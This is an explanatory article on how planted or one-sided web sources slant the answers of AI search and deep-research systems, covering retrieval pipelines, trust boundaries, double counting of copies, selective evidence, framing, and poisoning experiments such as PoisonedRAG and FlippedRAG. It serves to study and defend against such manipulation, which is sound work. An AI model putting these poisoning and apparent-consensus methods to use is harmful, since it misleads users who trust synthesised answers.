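# How manipulated web sources can slant the answers of AI search and summarisation systems

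## How does an AI search system turn web pages into an answer?

An AI search system is a language model (a program that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text) that looks up web pages and writes an answer from them. ChatGPT and Gemini work this way when they search the web, as do the summaries that now appear above ordinary search results, such as Google's AI Overviews. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 US adults, 60% said they read such summaries and 42% said they use chatbots to search for information.

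AI search systems base their answers on pages written by other people, some of whom have an interest in what the answer will be. Source contamination means deliberately adding or altering material so that AI search systems retrieve it and their answers shift. The material need not be false. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, study the effect of documents that are accurate but argue only one side of a question. How such material affects an answer depends on the steps between the web page and the answer, which are easiest to explain by following one question through them.

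### One question, step by step

Google explains its system to website owners using the example question "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". The model first writes several related queries, such as "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn", a step Google calls query fan-out. This step already shapes the answer, because these three queries will return pages on herbicides, chemical-free methods and prevention, but probably none on leaving the weeds for bees. Someone typing their own searches would choose which options to look for, perhaps without noticing.

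The next step is retrieval, which finds and ranks pages to select the ones the model will read. Google uses its ordinary search index and ranking for this, so a page that cannot appear in normal results with a snippet (the line or two of text under a link) cannot be used in an AI Overview. The general design, in which a model answers from documents fetched for the question, is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes the textbook version, which has a store of documents, a retriever and a generator. The retriever turns the query and the documents into embeddings, long lists of numbers that roughly capture meaning, and picks the passages closest to the query. The generator is the language model that writes from those passages. Many RAG systems search a fixed collection that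 few people can add to, such as a company's own manuals, whereas an AI search system applies the same design to the open web.

Some systems rank the candidates again with another method. Yang and colleagues point out that both rankings are based on relevance, and a set of pages can be highly relevant to a question even if they all argue the same side.

Few pages reach the model's context, the text available to it when it writes. In Yang and colleagues' system, the retriever offers 20 candidates and five go on to the model. A model may also answer without opening any pages, using only snippets, the one or two lines shown for each search result. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports an experiment in which different models received the same search results, and between 2.6% and 76.0% of answers came from snippets alone, depending on the model. Those answers were out of date in 6.4% of cases,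 against 1.3% where the model had opened a page and cited it. Unfaithful citations were also more common, at 6.4% against 2.3%. The rates pool seven model configurations, so part of the gap may come from weaker models that also read less. When a model uses only the snippet, whoever shapes that text supplies all the model's evidence about the page.

The model then writes a synthesis, which is an overall account produced by selecting, weighing and combining its sources. Users delegate more to the system at this step than at any other. If one page recommends a herbicide and another warns against it, the model has to determine which to follow, or whether to mention the disagreement. The text follows the sources closely. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) made cosmetic edits to 200 queries, such as removing a question mark or writing "what's" for "what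 is". The more an edit changed the list of sources behind an AI Overview, the more the wording of the summary changed (a correlation of 0.62).

The last step is adding citations. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of several public systems, counted about 10 sources per question for ChatGPT on politics and about 20 on the environment. Citations often give an answer only thin support, even though they make it look checkable. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 measurement in which citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in such answers. A citation also doesn't show how much a page contributed to the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore count separately whether a page reached the system, whether the answer cited it, and whether the answer mentioned the thing that the page promotes. Figures from different attack experiments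 often measure different events from this list, and the figure for one event can be high while the figure for another is low.

### Compared with a page of links

A page of links leaves most of this work to the reader. She sees about ten titles with the names of their sites, opens two or three, may or may not notice that one of the sites sells weedkiller, and makes up her own mind. Outsiders can also influence the ranking of these links through search engine optimisation, a business that Zhang and colleagues put at more than $80 billion a year. But the reader can see that the pages disagree and decide which disagreements matter to her.

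In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries through ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini to measure how much the results differ. An AI Overview appeared for 51.5% of the queries that came from a representative sample of real users. The summaries drew on about as many sources as the ordinary first page (9.2 against 8.8 on average), but only 18% of all the sources that either one returned for a query appeared in both. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) similarly reports that fewer than half of the AI Overview links appeared among the top ten ordinary results, and fewer than 60% among the top hundred.

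AI search systems also tend to use less well-known sources than ordinary search does. The first-ranked source came from one of the thousand most popular sites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Less popular sites are not necessarily worse, and Grossman and colleagues found that the AI systems were no more likely to cite sites with security threats. On questions about politicians, 11.4% of AI Overview sources came from sites with a questionable credibility rating, slightly more than the 10.6% for ordinary search, but the ratings covered only about half of the sources. For contamination, the obscurity of the sources matters more than their average quality, because a newcomer can set up a small site far more easily than get a text into a famous one.

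Some well-known sites are missing from AI answers by choice. Grossman and colleagues list 21 large publishers, including the BBC, Reuters, the *New York Times* and *Nature*, that Gemini never cited in their tests. All of them use Google's crawler setting to keep their content out of Gemini's answers. Publishers may have good reasons to opt out, since they depend on their articles for income, but each reliable source that leaves gives the remaining sources more influence over the answers.

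The answer the user sees is also more of a verdict. On debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to slow global warming, 33.4% of AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no. Gemini did so in 5.6% of cases, so this depends on how the system is designed. Google displays three of the sources beside the summary and puts the rest behind a button. Few people seem to look beyond the summary. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026) reports Pew data on 68,879 Google searches from March 2025, in which people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. This doesn't establish that the summaries caused the difference, because Google may show them mostly for questions that need no click.

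The product these figures describe keeps changing. Google has since combined AI Overviews with AI Mode, its other AI search feature, into one search experience, according to its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

### Deep research repeats the loop

A deep-research agent is an AI search system that plans sub-questions, searches in many rounds and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all sell one. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that these agents increasingly share one architecture, a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising.

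*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the agent to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a list of titles, addresses and snippets. A fetch returns the text of one page. What the agent collects goes into an evidence pool D = {d₁, …, dₙ}, and at the end the model writes the report

r = f_θ(q, D),

where q is the user's question and f_θ is the model with its trained parameters θ. The formula is bare, but it shows where contamination acts. Someone who changes D can change r while the question and the model stay exactly as they were.

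Luo and colleagues survey 34 studies of attacks and defences and divide the agent's work into four stages: planning, retrieval, evidence integration and report generation. In planning, the agent breaks the question into parts and writes queries for each. For the lawn question, it might look into soil, mowing, herbicides and cost, and so it decides for the user which aspects matter. In retrieval, it chooses the sources. In evidence integration, it removes duplicates, judges credibility and resolves conflicts. Luo and colleagues separate this stage from retrieval because fetching a bad page and relying on it are different failures. They write that most systems have no explicit procedure for judging credibility and depend on the model's implicit sense of which sources look authoritative, consistent and recent. In report generation, the agent decides the order, the emphasis and what to leave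 out.

The agent can repeat the stages and vary their order. What it has read determines what it looks for next, so a single early page can steer the later research. For example, if an early page blames the weeds on acid soil, the agent may then search for soil tests and lime, and the next pages it reads will be about those.

An agent that searches tens or hundreds of times has more chances to find a page that contradicts a planted one, but its report may also be harder to check. Luo and colleagues note that one polluted conclusion may sit among dozens of correct citations. A reader who checks three of those citations will probably find nothing wrong. Agents also may not use their extra reading well. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) draws on about 1,000 reports and finds that the agents mostly understood their tasks but struggled to integrate and verify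 evidence, even with no attacker involved.

### Where outsiders can reach in

In security research, a trust boundary is a point where a system interacts with something it has no good reason to trust. Luo and colleagues identify five in a deep-research agent.

| Boundary | What meets there | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | The user and the agent | The request itself may be malicious |
| B2 | The agent and the web, including search engines | Anyone can publish a page, and outside companies determine the ranking |
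| B3 | The agent and the channel that delivers results | Advertisements, a compromised relay or an outside search service can insert or replace results; observers can see the queries |
| B4 | Evidence integration and planning | Material already read determines the next searches |
| B5 | The report and whoever uses it | People or other programs take the report as a conclusion |

Source contamination enters mainly at B2, which Luo and colleagues call the widest and most studied boundary. Methods range from publishing a new page to editing one that agents already retrieve often. For Google's own summaries, the boundary is somewhat narrower than it appears in the table, because Google runs both the model and the ranking and can act against spam in both, though it doesn't write the pages.

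Material that has crossed B2 passes through B4 into the agent's further searches and then through B5 into the reader's opinion, without any further action by an attacker. If someone posts the agent's report online, it becomes a web page that another system may retrieve. A plain AI search system that searches once and answers has no B4, but it has the other four boundaries.

### What contamination is not

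Prompt injection, which people often confuse with contamination, also enters through web pages. It means hiding instructions to the model inside a page it reads. For example, a gardener's praise for a weedkiller is evidence, honest or not, but invisible text telling the model to recommend the weedkiller is an injection. The model should ignore that instruction, and developers can at least try to train it to treat everything on a web page as data. The praise can still influence the answer after that training, because the model is supposed to draw conclusions from data. Luo and colleagues therefore argue that treating the security of research agents as a special case of prompt injection is insufficient.

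Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing web content so that AI search systems retrieve, cite or recommend it. GEO is hard to separate from contamination, because even a manufacturer who publishes a clear and accurate product page wants to shift answers. Luo and colleagues describe a continuum from legitimate optimisation to malicious manipulation. Google tells site owners that useful content needs no special tricks, and that producing separate pages for every variation of a query, mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers, violates its spam policy. Grossman and colleagues doubt that GEO works reliably, because Gemini and AI Overviews shared only 11% of their sources, and AI Overviews listed different sources even when the same query was run twice.

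Much of the laboratory work on contamination is known as RAG poisoning. These experiments usually assume that the attacker knows the question and has access to the retriever, and that the system searches only once. Luo and colleagues explain why none of these assumptions holds for a research agent on the open web, which rewrites its queries, depends on a commercial search engine and searches repeatedly. A success rate from a RAG experiment therefore doesn't necessarily apply to a public product.

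Training-data poisoning happens earlier, by planting material in the text a model learns from. It changes the model's parameters, so it can affect answers even when the model doesn't search. Contaminating the evidence pool leaves the parameters unchanged and takes effect without retraining. The same web page can do both if a company also collects it for training.

AI search systems also make many mistakes that nobody planned. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won, and the AI Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained the claim. The answer would have looked the same if a betting syndicate had written the post. Luo and colleagues include such natural failures in their survey because the harm and many of the defences are the same. To attribute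 a slant to planted material, researchers need to know what the system would have written without it. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, compared a report based on clean search results with one based on altered results for the same question.

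## Why can a synthesis mislead when each statement in it is true?

Suppose someone asks an AI search system whether a certain weedkiller is safe on a lawn where a dog plays. The system reads five pages, reports each one correctly and concludes that the product is safe. A fact-checker checking each line would find no errors. The conclusion may still deserve far less confidence than it inspires, because it depends on things that no single line covers: how many separate tests the five pages draw on, what the unread pages report, and what the answer compares the weedkiller with.

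If five web pages say that tests found a weedkiller safe for dogs, an AI summary of them can mislead in several ways, and someone who wants a particular answer can exploit each one. All five pages may rely on a single test by the manufacturer. This is apparent consensus, agreement among sources that look independent but share one origin or sponsor. Or the tests may be separate, but the ones that found sick dogs never reached the system. Or every page may compare the product with an older, more poisonous weedkiller and none with pulling the weeds by hand, so that "safe" comes to mean "safer than the old one". That comparison is part of a frame, a way of presenting a subject that determines which aspects, causes and standards of comparison count. A planted frame is one that someone puts into sources so that it will appear in later answers.

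Checking facts doesn't help much against any of this. Yang and colleagues point out that most defences against poisoned sources rely on finding an error in the planted text. An answer that faithfully restates one-sided documents can even score well on RAGAS, a set of quality measures for RAG systems, because these measures assess whether the answer agrees with its sources and addresses the question.

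### Five sources or one

The difference that copies make is easiest to see in odds. Start at even odds, 1 to 1, which means that the reader considers the claim as likely to be true as false. A source favours the claim 2 to 1 if its report would be twice as likely in a world where the claim is true as in a world where it is false. By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the odds by one such factor for each independent source:

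odds after reading = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

With five independent sources at 2 to 1 each, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1. That is a probability of 32/33, or about 97%.

If four of the five sources copied the first, it is wrong to multiply the odds by 2 for each source. An independent test is informative because it could have come out the other way. A copy of the first source would read the same whether the claim is true or false, so its factor is 1. Together, the five sources justify odds of only 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that the claim is true. Someone who treats them as independent would put the chance that it is false at one in 33, when it is one in three.

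Many real reports are only partly independent of each other. Two reporters who interview the same expert repeat her mistakes and add a few of their own, but each may catch something the other missed. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports provide when each is right 65% of the time. The table shows their results for three agreeing reports from one source, and the resulting belief of a reader who starts at 50%.

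| Correlation between the reports | Worth in independent reports | Justified belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate errors) | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

An older formula by Clemen and Winkler applies to measurements with normally distributed errors. If the errors of every pair of sources have correlation ρ, then k sources provide as much information as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, five sources are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to just under 2. After the first few, extra pages from the same origin should therefore hardly change a reader's view.

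"Count each source once" is therefore only a rough rule. Shao and colleagues instructed several language models to follow it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744 test cases where the reports carried the same source label but erred independently, and the models' estimates moved further from the correct probability.

Copying is common, and most of it is innocent. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher because the sample left out many matching articles. Of 150 matched pairs they labelled, 52 shared a news-agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner and 8 reproduced a press release (27 were false matches). According to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), the Cochrane Handbook,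 a guide for reviews of medical evidence, addresses this problem by telling reviewers to link all the papers that report one study and treat them as one study.

Language models can be more likely to accept a false claim when several outlets carry the same report. Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people, so that the models had only the reports to go on. With one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims and phi4 accepted 21%. With three identical reprints from different outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%, though with ten the figures fell to 44% and 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, went from 64% with one report to 76% with three identical ones, which could be chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. When a note said that three identical reports were reprints of one story, it accepted none. Capable models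 can evidently use information about where reports come from if they have it, but a sponsor who spreads a text over several websites has no reason to attach such a note.

The way a system packages its sources also affects its answer. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words in the same order, either as one record or split into four. Splitting the words added 10 to 33 percentage points to the weight of the answer they supported. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, used documents that contradicted a model's initial answer. Paraphrases of a single document changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, while distinct documents changed it in 63% to 68%. But when the answer changed, it took fewer distinct documents (about 1.4 on average) than paraphrases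 (about 2).

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that most models give repeated messages less weight than their response to a single message would predict, so they seem to detect some kinds of dependence. The size of the error therefore varies with the model and the form of the copies. But Liu and colleagues prove that when the same visible text could have come from one origin or several, no method that reads only the text can always tell which, so a model cannot eliminate the error by reading more carefully.

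### A selection from a divided record

A synthesis can mislead even when none of its sources are copies. Suppose researchers have published twenty independent findings on a claim, ten for it and ten against, each changing the odds by a factor of 2. The factors cancel, so the full record supports a probability of 50%. If an AI search system retrieves only five of the findings, four for and one against, a reader who relies on them reaches odds of 2⁴ / 2 = 8 to 1, or about 89%. The answer may still look fair because it mentions a dissenting result.

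Chance alone could produce this. Five findings picked at random from the twenty would come out exactly four to one in favour about 14% of the time, and four to one against equally often. Over many questions and readers, chance errors therefore go in both directions, unlike a sponsor's errors, which all go in the same direction.

A reader who knows about the sponsor can correct for its selection of findings. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay about this problem, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, notes that a partisan's list conveys both that the items are true and that the partisan chose to present them. Knowing that the items were selected can cancel most of the support they seem to provide. Suppose the sponsor shows five supporting findings out of twenty. Taken at face value, they put the odds that the claim is true at 32 to 1, or 97%. But if each finding has one chance in three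 of supporting a false claim, at least five of the twenty will support it 85% of the time. Since the sponsor could usually produce such a list even for a false claim, the list should raise the reader's confidence only from 50% to 54%.

A reader can correct for selective evidence only if they know that someone selected it and roughly how much there was to choose from. An AI search system usually has neither piece of information about the pages it retrieves.

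### A propagandist who shares only real results

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to test how far such selection can mislead. Its historical case is the tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking. The industry's strategy included promoting independent studies that happened to suit it.

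The model contains scientists, policy makers and a propagandist. The scientists want to know which of two actions is better, for example two medical treatments. Everyone knows that action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. In each round, every scientist who favours B tries it a fixed number of times and shares the result with colleagues, and they all update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The policy makers do no experiments. They start sceptical, putting the probability that B is better between 0 and 50%, and update on the results of the scientists they listen to. The propagandist wants the policy makers to prefer A. He sees all the scientists' results and passes on only those that happen to favour A.

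Someone who wants to mislead readers can select real results that point the wrong way by chance. If option B succeeds 55% of the time and an experiment consists of ten trials, about 26% of experiments will have fewer than five successes. Twenty scientists honestly testing B will produce about five such results each time they all run the experiment.

Weatherall and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times. Without the propagandist, the policy makers lagged slightly behind the scientists but ended with accurate beliefs. With the propagandist, in many settings, the policy makers became nearly certain of the wrong theory while the scientists became more than 99% sure of the right one, even though nobody in the model falsified or withheld a study.

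They describe the process as a tug of war. If b is a policy maker's belief that B is better, then on average

b(next round) = Y_P × Y_S × b(this round),

where Y_S is the pull of the scientists, always above 1, and Y_P is the pull of the propagandist, always below 1. If the product is below 1, belief in the truth shrinks round after round, and a long scientific debate helps the propagandist. He does worse when experiments are large, when the difference between A and B is large, and when policy makers listen to more scientists. More research doesn't necessarily weaken him. If policy makers listen to a fixed number of scientists, a bigger scientific community often makes things worse, because it gives him more chance results to choose from. An AI search system that reads five pages however many exist is in a similar position.

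In a second version, the propagandist runs his own experiments and publishes only the ones that favour A. His best strategy is to make them as small as possible. With 1,000 trials, he could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish the roughly 450 failures, but a single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly go against him. Sharing other people's results is often even more effective, as well as cheaper and less risky.

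One weakness of the model is that its policy makers follow Bayes' rule but treat every result as if nobody had selected it. A fully informed reader would discount the propagandist's results, as in the example of the five findings out of twenty, and Weatherall and colleagues suggest studying such readers in future work. The model also lets a policy maker hear the same result from both the scientist and the propagandist, so double counting could have caused some of the effect. When the researchers removed this possibility, the propagandist became weaker, particularly against policy makers with many contacts. The pattern stayed the same, however, so selection can mislead even without repetition.

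### Frames that decide what counts

Odds apply to a fixed claim, but a frame can change which claim the reader weighs. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing as selecting certain sides of a subject and making them "more salient" in a text, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, so that the text promotes a certain view. The view can have up to four parts: what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge those responsible, and what to do about it. His example is American news during the cold war, which treated certain foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement and support for the other side as the remedy.

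A frame's omissions matter as much as its contents. Entman recounts an experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. When told instead that 400 people would die under it, an equally true description of the same outcome, 22% chose it.

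A frame can also persist when a text reports disagreement. According to Entman, American news before the 1991 Gulf War reported a real dispute over whether to go to war soon or give sanctions more time, but did not present negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as an option. He therefore distinguishes scattering opposing facts through a text from challenging its dominant frame. Similarly, an AI answer may list two advantages and two drawbacks of a weedkiller without mentioning that the reader could leave the weeds alone.

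Planted frames often concern causes. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes companies that fund and spread accurate research to draw attention away from their own products. Coca-Cola supported research on exercise and body weight, and much of it was not criticised as bad science. The tobacco industry publicised other causes of lung disease, including asbestos, air pollution and coal smoke.

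O'Connor and Freeborn use a small probability model to explain why true statements can mislead even a rational reader. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that sugary drinks are making people obese and a 40% chance that inactivity is. When she learns that obesity has risen, these probabilities go up to 77% and 52%, since each cause would explain the rise. Then good research convinces her that inactivity is a cause. The probability she gives to sugary drinks falls to 63%, because inactivity is now enough to explain the rise. Statisticians call this "explaining away".

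The reader has made no mistake up to this point, but O'Connor and Freeborn argue that she receives too much evidence about one cause and too little about the other, and that the company chose the distracting cause for its effect on her beliefs. This is their reply to the objection that she now simply knows more. A fair comparison between the causes would need equally thorough evidence on each. On this view, distraction by causes is partly a case of selection in which the missing studies address a different question. That makes it harder to notice, because a reader who looks for missing studies on exercise will find none.

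Other frames mislead by leaving out a comparison. O'Connor and Freeborn mention American political groups with oil and gas funding that publicise bird deaths from wind turbines. Turbines do kill birds, but fossil fuels harm birds much more, and a reader who sees only the turbine figures can't make that comparison.

Entman, who was writing about people, warns that a frame in a text doesn't necessarily influence its audience. Whether language models pass planted frames on to their readers has to be tested by experiment. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an early indication in *FORGE*, where they found that a planted frame can reappear in a research agent's report as apparently factual premises.

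### Every summary selects

Every summary leaves something out. A person or program that reduces twenty findings to five has to apply some standard of relevance, and readers will disagree about that standard. Selection alone cannot be the fault, since every encyclopedia article also selects. Critics also cannot simply compare an answer with an ideal neutral one, because people who disagree about a subject usually disagree about what a neutral account of it would contain.

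The counterfactual test avoids this difficulty by comparing the system's report with the one it would have produced without the planted material. In the notation of the previous section, these reports are f_θ(q, D) and f_θ(q, D′), where D′ is the evidence pool the system would have collected if the planted pages had never existed. The system's ordinary selection tendencies affect both reports, so they can't account for a consistent difference between them. Weatherall and colleagues make the same comparison when they run their model with and without the propagandist.

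On real systems, D′ has to include the pages that would have moved up to replace the planted ones, and it has to allow for different searches a research agent might have gone on to make. Sources also vary from run to run, so a single pair of answers proves little, and researchers have to compare many runs of each kind. They also have to remove copies as a group. If five pages repeat one claim, deleting any one of them may change nothing, so each page tested alone will look harmless.

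Asking a model which sources influenced it is unreliable. Naphade removed documents one at a time to find which removal changed the model's belief most, and compared that document with the one the model named as decisive. Llama-3.1-70B named the right document for 26% of the questions. With about nine documents per question, guessing would have been right about 11% of the time.

The test measures influence, which is not always harmful, since an excellent new study would also change the answer. To call a change misleading, one has to show that it moved the answer away from what the wider record supports, as in the shift from 50% to 89%. The comparison is easy in that example because the record consists of twenty equal findings. For most real questions, someone has to judge the quality of the studies, and for frames there may be no agreed record to compare with.

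### Advocates may argue one side

Manufacturers praise their products, and campaign groups publish the studies that support their cause. Neither owes the public a balanced account. Courts even depend on partisanship. Each side has a motive to present the evidence the other omits, so the judge should hear all of it.

An AI search system lacks some of the safeguards of a court, where the judge knows whom each speaker represents and hears from both sides. On the web, a company may have good reason to publish fifty pages about its weedkiller, while nobody earns anything from a page about pulling weeds by hand. Many questions also have more than two sides. And a synthesis can restate an advocate's argument in the system's own neutral voice, identifying the advocate only through a link that few people open.

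It would be wrong to treat all one-sided pages as attacks, or to ignore a finding because a partisan supplied it. Weatherall and colleagues mention that the tobacco industry supported the work of Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The industry wanted a distraction, but people who worked with asbestos needed to know about the link.

When one sponsor speaks through ten sites that appear unrelated, each page may be accurate, but together they give a false impression of how many people reached the conclusion independently. The sponsor has a right to argue its own side, but not to invent supporters. Cases like Coca-Cola's are harder to judge because the scientists are real, believe what they write and might have written it anyway. O'Connor and Freeborn would separate industry money from science more strictly where the two conflict, but this could also deprive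 the public of some good research.

### Some questions are settled

Suppose the odds of a claim start even, and each finding doubles them if it supports the claim or halves them if it opposes it. If eighteen of twenty findings support the claim and two oppose it, the odds are 2¹⁸ / 2² = 65,536 to 1 in its favour. A balanced answer that presented one finding from each side would mislead the reader by leaving them at 50%, when a correct answer would strongly favour the claim.

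Weatherall and colleagues also tested this in their model. They replaced the propagandist with a journalist who is the policy makers' only source and reports one result for each theory in every round. The idea comes from the Fairness Doctrine, an American rule that from 1949 to 1987 required broadcasters to present controversial topics in a balanced way. They compared this journalist with one who reports two random results and one who reports everything. Balanced reporting never made the policy makers' beliefs more accurate, and in many settings it made them much less accurate. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, because the results in favour of the better theory were stronger on average, but they moved much more slowly.

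The balance of an answer does not by itself show whether its sources were manipulated. A sponsor on the losing side of a settled question benefits from an answer that calls the question controversial. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by studying one-sided sources only on questions that have no single accepted answer. Outside a study, someone has to decide which questions those are, and the tobacco industry wanted people to believe that whether smoking causes cancer was one of them.

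### A single false statement can be enough

Some deceptions work without a synthesis because they need only one false statement. If an AI search system gives a fraudster's telephone number as an airline's support line, an accurate summary of the airline's reputation won't protect a customer who calls the number without weighing evidence.

Models can also readily accept a claim from a single source. In Metales and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the false claims about invented people after one report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64%. Without any report, the models accepted almost none. A sponsor may not need to create apparent consensus about a person or company if the model has no other information about them.

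This objection limits the argument about synthesis but does not refute it, because the argument is that checking each statement is not enough, even if it is necessary. Anyone can catch the fake support number by comparing it with the airline's own site, but the reader at 89% has no single statement to look up.

It is harder to say which kind of harm is greater overall. In scoring contaminated reports, Pan and colleagues weight each framing claim at 8 and each factual claim at 4, on the theory that a frame affects how people read everything else. They chose these weights themselves and have not yet calibrated them against human readers' reactions.

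## How far do one-sided sources move an answer?

Yang and colleagues measured how much answers change when someone adds accurate but one-sided documents to the collection that a RAG system searches. They used 210 questions, five on each of 42 controversial topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription. The collection already held short texts on each topic from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments for and against. A language model rewrote similar material into new documents of 45 to 82 words, each arguing for one side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 new documents and concluded that the sources supported every claim in them.

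For each question, a language model received five retrieved documents and wrote three to five sentences based on them. In the main experiment, this model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

### Measuring the shift

A second model, GPT-5 mini, labelled each answer as supporting the proposition (+1), neutral (0) or opposing it (−1). The stance score is the mean of these values:

s = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ) / m

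The score runs from −1, where every answer opposes, to +1, where every answer supports. Refusals and blocked answers don't count, because treating them as zeros would make a model that often refuses look balanced. In a check of 50 answers, GPT-5 mini's label matched the human-reviewed one 45 times.

The poisoning share is n / (N + n), where N is the number of ProCon documents already in the collection on a topic and n is the number added. Adding 7 documents to about 30 gives 7/37, or 18.9%. But the whole collection had more than 50,000 documents, and the additions for all 42 topics together made up less than 1% of it.

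| Documents added per topic | Average poisoning share | Score with supporting documents | Score with opposing documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.043 | +0.043 |
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

A score of +0.373 means that, in every 100 answers, about 37 more supported the proposition than opposed it. For example, 50 could be in favour, 13 against and 37 neutral, or 60 in favour, 23 against and 17 neutral. Some answers would have been supportive without the documents, so the score doesn't mean that the documents changed 37 answers.

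The change is the difference from the first row. At the highest dose, the documents moved the score by 0.33 in one direction and 0.37 in the other. An answer adds 2 to the total if it switches from opposing to supporting, and 1 if it switches from neutral to supporting. So at least one in six answers must have changed, and probably more.

The first row is less reliable than the rest because it comes from an earlier run, and Yang and colleagues have no record of which version of the model produced it. This matters most at the lowest dose, two documents per topic. With two supporting documents, the 95% confidence interval runs from +0.014 to +0.215. It excludes zero, which is the comparison the paper makes, but it includes the first row's +0.043, so this result could be chance. Still, it doesn't overlap with the interval for two opposing documents (−0.234 to −0.019), so even two documents per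 topic made some difference.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test at 18.9% with four other models, but report no scores for them without added documents, so we can't tell how much of Llama 4 Maverick's +0.495 came from the additions and how much from a leaning in the model or the original collection. The average shift can still be calculated without that baseline, because it is half the gap between a model's two scores. If P is the score with supporting documents, C the score with opposing ones and b the unknown baseline, the two shifts are P − b and b − C, and their average is (P − C) / 2.

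| Model | Supporting documents | Opposing documents | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.40 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.21 |

Four of the five models moved about equally far, and Gemma moved about half as far. If Gemma's answers leaned slightly in favour to begin with, at about +0.11, opposing documents moved it as far as supporting ones did, even though its score of −0.095 makes it look almost unaffected by them. Refusals and content filters also removed up to 18 of Gemma's 210 answers, against at most five for DeepSeek, Kimi and Llama.

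### Attacks on facts and attacks on opinions

Research on RAG poisoning began with attacks that produce false answers to factual questions. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attack that adds five false texts per question to a database of millions of texts and obtains the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attack works only if the system retrieves more false texts than correct ones. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), Lu, Li and colleagues limited the same attack to one text per question, and it succeeded in only 22% to 46% of cases, depending on the model and question set.

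The one-sided documents in Yang's experiment shifted the model's answers without filling most of its five slots. At the highest dose, they filled an average of 1.7 slots when they supported the proposition and 1.4 when they opposed it. Planted documents probably need fewer slots on contested questions than on factual ones. A planted document on a factual question has to outweigh genuine documents that mostly agree, whereas one or two can shift the answer to a contested question because the genuine documents already disagree.

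Two attacks target opinions directly. *FlippedRAG* (2025) raises the proportion of documents with the attacker's chosen stance among the top three results for a question. *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) is designed to shift the answers to a group of related questions on one topic. Both are black-box attacks, meaning the attacker can't see inside the retriever or the model.

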